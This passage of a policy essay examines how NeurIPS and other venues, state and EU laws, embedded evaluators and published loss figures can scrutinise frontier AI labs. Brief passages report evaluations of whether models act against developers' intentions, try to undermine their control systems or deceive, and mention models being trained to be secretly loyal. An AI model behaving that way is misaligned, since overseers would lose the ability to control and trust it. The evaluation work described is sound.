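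However, the claim is one sentence in a report by people who ran the NeurIPS process. One of them, William Isaac, worked at DeepMind, so he was well placed to know but not a neutral observer. The report gives no example of a project that an internal review changed. A company also decides how much power its reviewers have and can overrule them when a product is at stake. The reported suppression of unflattering comparisons at Google suggests that its internal review of papers has also served commercial purposes.

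Training is a more general route. Many people at frontier labs wrote impact statements or filled in checklists as students, and acceptance at a conference helped some of them get hired. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the impact statement valued the thinking it required more than the text, and 16% of respondents had asked for outside help. This suggests that the exercise made some authors think, but it is not evidence that they made different decisions years later under a company's deadlines.

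Such habits may not survive, however. Researchers learned at the same conferences that good scientists describe their methods and share their code, but OpenAI and Google overrode that norm when it became expensive, and most of their staff stayed. Considering social consequences is a newer habit than publishing, and many NeurIPS authors spent less than an hour on it, so companies could probably override it at least as easily. It may last longer where it costs the employer little, for instance in how a team documents a dataset.

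Lab staff also serve as organisers and reviewers, which keeps them in contact with the conference's standards after they stop publishing their best work. The organising committee listed on the NeurIPS (2026) website includes seven people affiliated with Google DeepMind and others from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. If staff bring conference norms back to their companies through this service, Google is much more exposed to those norms than its two closest rivals. Employees of those rivals may well review papers, but reviewing teaches them to judge other people's work, and they need not apply the same standards to a secret project.

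The safety research that labs publish goes through normal peer review. Anthropic has submitted papers on sycophancy and on bypassing safeguards to conferences, where reviewers can question the evidence and ask whether the authors warned the companies affected. This gives conferences some influence over how labs test models and disclose weaknesses. But published safety work already aims to reduce harm, and conference rules do not bind the teams that build the models.

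Finally, frontier labs use methods that other people publish. Google built the transformer around the attention mechanism, which university researchers had already introduced. A more recent method that labs might use comes from *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2024. According to that year's NeurIPS fact sheet, the method scores each token of the training data using a reference model trained on high-quality text, then concentrates training on the high-scoring tokens. Any lab could adopt this method without telling anyone or considering the risks the paper discusses.

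A conference can affect this supply more by discouraging the use of a particular dataset. In 2022 NeurIPS gave authors and reviewers a list of datasets that their creators had withdrawn. If researchers abandon a dataset, it gradually disappears from the experiments that others build on. But frontier labs assemble most of their training data themselves and don't publish a list of what they use. To keep a general training method from the labs, a conference would have to discourage the research itself, which ethics review has hardly ever tried to do.

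The internal reviews at Microsoft and DeepMind are the best evidence that conference norms have influenced companies beyond the papers they submit. The other routes are plausible, but there is clearer evidence of contact between conferences and labs than of any change in what the labs build.

### Volunteers, companies and the sanctions dispute

A conference that wanted to be tougher on labs would also have to consider how much it needs them. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Organizer Nominations*, Lin and Pascanu describe the conference as mostly the work of volunteers. Pascanu, one of its two general chairs, works at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the main track had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions. Because submissions had more than doubled in five years, the program chairs had to appoint more first-time area chairs. Losing a large company's volunteers or sponsorship would hurt the conference.

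Company staff also help run the ethics process. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind chaired the first ethics review in 2020, and two of the three ethics review chairs listed for 2026 are affiliated with companies, Microsoft Research and Intel. There seems to be no public evidence that they have weakened a rule to help an employer, and people like Gabriel helped create the rules. But an organiser who proposed a rule that would burden frontier labs might have to defend it to their own manager. Organisers might avoid such proposals without any threat from a sponsor or employer, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

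The clearest case of outsiders forcing NeurIPS to change a rule came in March 2026 and concerned sanctions rather than ethics. The conference's new handbook barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government database to show which ones. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that earlier restrictions had covered only the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals List, which the United States often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The linked database was much broader. It included dozens of Chinese entities, among them major telecom firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

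Opposition grew within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers were resigning in protest and that the China Computer Federation wanted its community to disengage unless NeurIPS changed the rule. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, said it would stop funding members' trips to NeurIPS and support other conferences instead. It also planned to stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026).

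The same day, NeurIPS apologised, restored the narrower restriction and explained that a miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to the wrong tool. But The Wire China reported in April that the fallout had continued and that some Chinese scientists had refused invitations to help oversee the review process.

If the association carried out its threats, fewer researchers would submit without travel money, and those who did would gain less from an acceptance that their evaluators ignored. NeurIPS had good reason to fear losing Chinese authors, who had already contributed to 16% of its accepted papers in 2020, by Ashurst and colleagues' count. But the rule it gave up was one that it said it had never intended and that the law did not require. A conference might resist much longer to keep an ethics rule it believed in.

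The best-documented pressure came from researchers and their professional bodies, not from the companies on the list. A frontier lab would find it harder to organise similar pressure, because it cannot decide whether universities count NeurIPS papers, and even Google contributed only about 3% of the papers accepted in 2025. Google could make a serious threat to withdraw its papers, sponsorship and volunteers at once, but carrying it out would mean losing a useful place to recruit. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer visible organisers to withdraw. They also have less need to fight a rule about capabilities research, because they can avoid it by continuing not to submit any.

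## Who else can now set conditions on frontier research?

Governments can set conditions for any lab that sells its models in their markets, while a conference's rules apply only to labs that submit papers. California and the European Union now require AI companies to disclose some information about their strongest models, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and both have published a measure of training progress that labs usually keep secret.

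### State laws in America

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. When larger developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

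Large developers give some information only to the state. They send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

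SB 53 doesn't require a company to reveal a model's architecture, training methods or compute. A company may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes if it describes the kind of information removed and keeps the full version for five years. The company also writes its own framework. California can penalise the company for breaking that framework but doesn't approve it in advance.

The compute threshold may also be too high for some leading models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, so McCandlish's remark is not enough to determine which models the Act covers. But the Act does not require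 a report at release for a model whose total is below the threshold, however capable it is, although Anthropic publishes long system cards anyway.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act will not require companies to publish their training recipes either.

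### What Europe can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose more about how they built their models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 for models they released before that date. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, like the form OpenAI filled in for GPT-6 Astra. It must also document the model's architecture, parameter count, training methods, main design choices, data origins and compute, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, so outsiders don't see the documentation.

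The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The company must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above this threshold but below California's. DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴, is below both.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can demonstrate compliance in another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it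 from the European market.

| Part of the training recipe | What the public must get | What a regulator can get |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | Nothing | EU: both, on request |
| Training data | EU and California: a broad summary | EU: origin, selection and amount, on request |
| Compute | Nothing | EU: the amount, on request |
| Training methods | Nothing | EU: a description with the main design choices, on request |
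| Code | Nothing | EU: possible access during an evaluation |

California's entry in the table comes from a separate law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets.

The AI Office can therefore obtain most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, and more than NeurIPS requires of a paper on a closed model. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. If a lab invents a training method and never uses it in a product, or runs an experiment that fails, neither the public nor a regulator will usually hear about it.

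### Evaluators before they moved in

An outside evaluator depends on the company's consent. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR tested how much it could learn with the consent of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered a questionnaire.

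In July, METR's Ajeya Cotra described the questionnaire's limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk, so METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read (all four companies said no) but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Cotra wrote that lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and that for months only a small group at METR could discuss the material. When METR talked to more people, new considerations came up immediately.

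METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and its review resembled an academic referee's report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

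Conference reviewers who reached that verdict could have recommended rejection. METR could only publish its opinion and expect Anthropic to revise the report, and Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

### METR inside Anthropic

Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI, despite their September promises of independence, had sought control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on site might take secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Citing the same report, Stan writes that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

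Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a week later. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information on compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and tell the public what they concluded from it.

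METR's first report under the new arrangement, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

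Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

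Even so, METR corrected the public record in one respect. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, reports that the private version of Anthropic's report sounds less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a view that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A conference reviewer who saw only the public report could not have found this difference.

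### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: the AI safety research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, METR, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model from different points in training.

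Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them under control. It secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo quotes these terms in an announcement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

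Transluce has a narrower assignment. For six weeks from early December, it will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI refuses access, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives or to that committee, and will publicly report what it asked for and did not get.

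Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. No law or independent body sets the terms of such agreements, and some experts warned Reuters that without agreed standards or legislation, labs could dictate how others examine them. An evaluator that objects can withdraw or complain publicly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that companies may give evaluators' findings little weight when deciding what to develop.

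### What outsiders can learn from pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have also released data without any evaluator in between, starting with the loss figures that OpenAI published for its base models on 22 November. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Its log-perplexity, or loss, on a text of *T* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ)

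where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean, *e*⁻ᴸ) rose from about 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model.

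The series gives competitors a good idea of which stage of training improved and when. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come from later training, such as teaching models to reason. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A competitor that had stopped investing in pretraining might reconsider after seeing this, even without knowing OpenAI's method.

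No one can work out the method from the loss, because many combinations of model size and data produce the same value. With the constants DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have about the same loss as one with 35 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion. Better data or architecture would also change the constants. The measurements are somewhat uncertain too, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

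Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models differ even more.

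| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not their values.

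### Why the two rivals published it

Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such an agreement is hard to negotiate if labs don't know how far along the others are, so somebody had to publish first. Kaplan wrote that he was responding in kind, and he offered to work with other labs on shared measures. But he doubted that limits should be based mainly on loss. A lab could change its loss by adjusting how it trains or tests a model, and a cap on loss could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

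Public pressure may have helped. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its figures, and he quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November.

The policy lawyer Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, strongly suspected, without inside information, that the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report included similar loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic published in December the kind of data it had considered too useful to competitors a month earlier. A rival's disclosure would then have led Anthropic to release what METR's access could not make public. This kind of openness can also end whenever one company decides to stop. Neither company released a training recipe.

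### Opening all the research

The AI Futures Project proposed a much wider form of disclosure in July 2026. Its Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together, so that neither country has to compromise on safety for fear that the other will get ahead. The plan relies on what the group calls total research transparency. Cotra explains that everyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, architecture and experimental results. Anyone could also run the same experiments as a lab's researchers. If the parties disliked something a lab was doing, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

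The plan would keep the trained weights secure, even from the lab's own researchers, and customer data private, but it would still open far more to outsiders than a published paper does. In the earlier formula for a conference's reach, the share of frontier work that outsiders could examine would be close to 100%, without anyone having to submit it.

Cotra supports the idea because outside scientists would no longer have to know in advance which information mattered. They could look through a lab's work, notice something unexpected and discuss it with anyone. If they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check directly whether a company was still using it. She expects researchers at competing companies to be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to catch a rival. Openness would also make it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to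 the company that made it.

Her own objections are mostly about feasibility. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for outside audits, which she thinks can achieve a lot. She still ranks them below full openness, which counts in her favour because audits are METR's business.

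The safety case for secrecy also applies, because a published training method would be available to countries and groups outside the agreement. Keeping the weights secure would not stop someone with enough chips from using the method to train a model, so Plan A needs to effectively control who can carry out large training runs. Companies might also spend less on research if competitors could use every result immediately, which would hurt science but might help a plan meant to slow the race.

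### How this differs from peer review

Each of these channels can reach work that a lab never submits to a conference, but with very different powers.

| Who examines the work | What they see | What they can require | If the lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS reviewers | The submitted paper | Revisions before acceptance | Rejection, if the lab submitted at all |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Risk frameworks and incident reports | Accurate reports and compliance with the company's own framework | Fines |
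| The EU's AI Office | Documentation covering much of the recipe | Risk assessment and safety measures | Fines or removal from the market |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and records, as agreed | Whatever the contract allows | A public statement that the lab refused |
| Readers of voluntary releases | The figures a lab selects | Nothing | Criticism |

Evaluators can act earlier than conference reviewers, who receive a finished paper. METR's access to saved versions of a model lets it trace a problem to a particular stage of training, and a lab could use the finding to change the next run. But a lab chooses its evaluators and can veto individual members of their staff, as OpenAI can at Transluce. At NeurIPS, the conference picks the reviewers, and authors cannot identify them.

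Conference peer review also relies on competitors, because the best judge of a new training method is often someone working on the same problem elsewhere. Labs, however, have designed the evaluator agreements to stop rivals from learning anything useful. Of the alternatives, only total research transparency would let rival scientists check one another's methods as thoroughly as peer review does.

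Legislators and evaluators differ from conferences in the subjects they cover as well. They concentrate on catastrophes, loss of control and, in Europe, copyright. NeurIPS reviewers also ask whether researchers obtained consent for a dataset, credited earlier work or paid crowdworkers fairly, and the evaluators' current projects would not necessarily uncover underpayment.

Finally, laws and evaluator agreements mostly apply to companies. A lab's legal department can answer the AI Office's questions without most of the researchers who built the model ever considering them. A conference asks named authors to explain their own work to their profession, and the same expectations apply when they change employers. SB 53 does protect some individual lab employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to report, or ask researchers to consider whether a particular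 method should be developed.

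## What could give conferences more influence over the labs?

Conferences can put pressure on a lab only by withholding something that researchers or companies want, such as an acceptance or a place in the exhibition hall. They can't fine a lab or inspect its models. Scientific journals are in much the same position, yet their editors have twice changed how a whole field handled its research. In 2005 medical editors got drug companies to disclose thousands of trials, and in 1940 physics editors helped keep work on nuclear fission secret.

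### How medical journals got companies to register trials

A drug company that runs several trials can mislead doctors by publishing only the favourable ones. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tried to stop this. Its statement *Clinical Trial Registration* announced that all 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if it was listed in a free public registry. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the time enrolment started, and trials already under way had until 13 September. Each entry had to state the treatment, the hypothesis and the outcomes the researchers would measure, so that readers could tell if the researchers later switched to a more flattering measure.

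Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main American registry before and after the deadline.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Companies' trials of treatments | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Companies registering trials | 328 | 575 |
| Companies' studies outside the federal requirement | 77 | 1,348 |

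The total rose by 73% in less than five months, with a spike around 13 September. Congress was considering a registration law at the time, and safety scandals over drugs such as Vioxx had put companies under pressure, so the editors can't take credit for the whole increase. But federal law already required companies to register some trials of new drugs, and company registrations rose most steeply for studies that the law did not cover. Registrations of treatment trials by universities, foundations and similar organisations rose just as steeply, from 273 to 4,825. Together with the timing, this is good evidence that the journals' rule worked.

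Companies often complied grudgingly. Zarin and colleagues found that companies had left the main outcome blank for 24% of the trials they added. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, but Novartis did so for only 8 of 239. Journals did not always enforce the rule either. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten leading medical journals were unregistered. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* found that 17% of the trials it studied in ICMJE journals had a substantially different main outcome by the time of publication.

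Drug companies complied because they needed the journals to sell drugs. In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005), Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that a favourable trial in a major journal was worth thousands of pages of advertising. A company would sometimes spend over a million dollars on reprints for doctors. The journal's name impressed them even if they never read the article. The journals depended on companies too, since one trial could bring in $100,000 of profit from reprints. A few months before the surge, Smith doubted that registration would make much difference.

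The timing of the requirement also mattered. A company had to decide whether to register a trial before it knew the result, so registration made sense if

*q* × *v* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the company will later want to publish in one of these journals, *v* is what publication would be worth, and *c* is the cost of registering, including whatever competitors learn. With invented figures of $20 million for *v* and $1 million for *c*, a company should register whenever *q* is above 5%. The rule therefore reached many trials that companies would never publish.

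Drug companies could also tolerate registering their clinical trials. *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) reports that companies and researchers initially resisted because they thought registration would be burdensome and stifle competition. But an entry described a trial, and a competitor who read it still couldn't sell a patented drug. Conditions are much less favourable for getting a lab to disclose the training recipe of a flagship AI model. The lab knows from the start that it will not submit the recipe, its customers don't ask whether NeurIPS accepted it, and disclosure would give competitors the method itself.

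### How physicists kept fission papers out of print

In spring 1939 Leo Szilard and a few other physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing data on fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the atomic bomb project. Meanwhile, as a compromise, Szilard and Enrico Fermi sent their results to the *Physical Review* to establish priority but asked the editor to delay publication. When Szilard (1940) sent the journal another manuscript in February, he told the editor that the government was interested in the subject for reasons of national defence.

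That April, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. Editors sent uranium papers they had doubts about to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small group of physicists and then told the editors what the group had decided. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview with Weart (1975), Breit recalled describing the group's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. The arrangement was voluntary, and the Smyth Report calls it very successful. Some authors waited years for publication. The papers on the discovery of plutonium appeared in April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

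The physicists' arrangement for secrecy and the medical editors' arrangement for disclosure both relied on authors who still had a reason to deal with a journal. A physicist who submitted a paper delayed publicity but kept a dated claim to the discovery. The war also gave most physicists a reason to cooperate that was unrelated to their careers.

After most physicists joined secret war work, they stopped submitting papers, so editors had almost none to refer to the committee and it lost its purpose. Frontier labs are now at a similar stage, because their researchers work under company secrecy rules and have little capabilities research to submit.

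### A price for the exhibition hall

Labs still want to recruit at conferences, so a conference could sell stands and sponsorships only to companies that disclosed details such as the size and data sources of their latest model. No one seems to have published a proposal for such a rule, although researchers have argued about corporate sponsorship for years.

The closest precedent is from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In 2022 its steering committee voted against accepting Google and Meta as sponsors. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, advised the conference not to write detailed criteria for such decisions. They expected any list to exclude some companies unfairly, fail to exclude others that it should, and draw the organisers into legalistic disputes. A sponsor that met the criteria might also present its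 acceptance as an endorsement. Barocas works at Microsoft Research, a conflict of interest acknowledged in the review. But case-by-case votes can seem inconsistent. FAccT took $75,000 from DeepMind in the same year that it turned Google down, although both had the same parent company.

A disclosure rule would be easier to apply than a judgement about a company's values, because organisers can check whether a parameter count is public. They would still have to decide which companies the rule covers. Trading firms such as Citadel publish less about their methods than OpenAI does, so a conference would have to exclude them too or explain why the rule applies only to companies that sell AI models.

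Small conferences could hardly afford to lose their sponsors. At FAccT in 2022, the venue, streaming and other essentials cost $386,500, while registration fees brought in $187,000. Without sponsors or a one-off grant, the fees would have had to double just to cover the essentials, and students would have felt the increase most. NeurIPS could probably replace a sponsor more easily. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) examined 172 conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that machine learning had gained many sponsors since 2015. But across computer science, fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. A large company that one conference turned away could therefore retaliate by withdrawing its sponsorship from several others.

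A lab that refused to disclose would lose its stand and perhaps other benefits, such as the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Its staff could still register, give talks and invite students to dinner nearby. If NeurIPS acted alone, the lab could also move its recruiting budget to ICML or ICLR. Under a joint rule, a lab would lose more by refusing, but probably not enough to make it disclose a training recipe. It might disclose a parameter count or a list of data sources.

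### Stricter rules for papers on closed models

Several groups of researchers want venues to be stricter about papers that use closed models. Most of these papers come from people outside the labs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that reviewers require authors to justify the conclusions they draw from closed models, and treat failure to do so as a valid reason for rejection. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) proposes that authors report the model version, its settings and the date they used it. It also proposes requiring them to test at least one open-source model, so that others could repeat part of the work if a company withdrew the closed one.

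The position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) went further and opposed using closed models as baselines, except in work such as audits. One of its arguments was that academics who test a commercial model improve the company's product for free, and often pay for access with public grants.

These rules would affect academics much more than labs. A lab whose models appeared in fewer papers would lose some publicity and free testing. To avoid that, it might keep old versions available for longer, which would make experiments easier to repeat, but it would be very unlikely to publish its training methods just so that researchers would keep using its models as baselines.

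Conferences could adopt such rules together fairly easily, because they would only have to add a few questions to their checklists. Many also use the same reviewing platform, OpenReview. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes using it to check authors' experimental logs and to show beside each accepted paper whether its software is available. A very strict rule could discourage independent research on the models that most people use, but an exemption for audits would prevent some of that.

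### Showing the evidence in confidence

A conference could also let a lab keep its evidence from the public if someone independent examined it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose this for papers arguing that a frontier model is safe enough, for instance because it falls below a danger threshold. They say the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Under their system, the strength of a paper's conclusion would depend on who had seen the evidence.

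| Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel | A strong but qualified claim |
| Nobody outside the lab | Background only, and never that a model is safe to release |

Their hypothetical example is a paper on training a model to refuse questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The authors publish the results of a public test, in which refusals rise from 71% to 94%. They show the panel 2,400 secret prompts that support a claim about the danger threshold. They may mention that 90 days of monitoring showed no increase in incidents, but may not cite this as evidence that the release was safe.

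The panel would have five to seven members from national AI safety institutes and from academics with no ties to the labs. NeurIPS would start by adding a few checklist questions, then let the panel review at most five papers in the second year. In the third year, NeurIPS would add public labels and penalties, including desk rejection for authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith, and would invite ICML and ICLR to join.

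Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that labs would publish elsewhere. They reply that labs submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS for the legitimacy of peer review. That description fit OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 much better than it fits either now. They also argue that if a lab can't show its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim. But readers would learn this from the conference only if the lab submitted the paper. A paper published on the lab's own blog instead would get no label and no review.

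This is a serious drawback, because safety research is a large part of what the labs still submit. The damage might be limited, since the rule covers only papers that draw conclusions about whether a model is safe enough or ready for release. It would not affect a study of how a model represents facts, for example. NeurIPS could also start with just the checklist questions and see whether labs withdraw papers before it introduces penalties.

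A conference could copy the physicists by accepting a sealed paper, recording the date and publishing the paper after an agreed delay, though nobody seems to have proposed this for withheld capabilities research. Researchers would eventually get credit that they might otherwise lose during an embargo, and ethics reviewers would see work that now never reaches them. But the best-qualified reviewers often work for competitors, and a leak could shorten a lab's lead by months. A lab that refused would lose little except credit for its researchers. It can already prove when it had a result by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, which reveals none of the contents. Sealed papers might also encourage secrecy, because labs could gain the prestige of an acceptance while keeping the work secret.

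### Peer review for model reports

*Nature*'s review of DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that outside experts can improve a company's account of a leading model. In an accompanying editorial, *Nature* encouraged other companies to submit accounts of their own models for review. Nobody seems to have proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR jointly require labs to do this, and the conferences could enforce such a requirement only by refusing something else, such as an exhibition stand, to labs that didn't comply.

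DeepSeek had less to lose from review than OpenAI would. It had already released the weights and explained the method, so reviewers' questions put few secrets at risk. A lab that declines review today loses almost nothing. If governments or large corporate customers cared about peer review as much as doctors do, labs would have a reason to submit. Vishwarupe and colleagues believe that regulators already distinguish between peer-reviewed findings and those that aren't. If they do, that has not been enough to get labs to submit reports on their flagship models.

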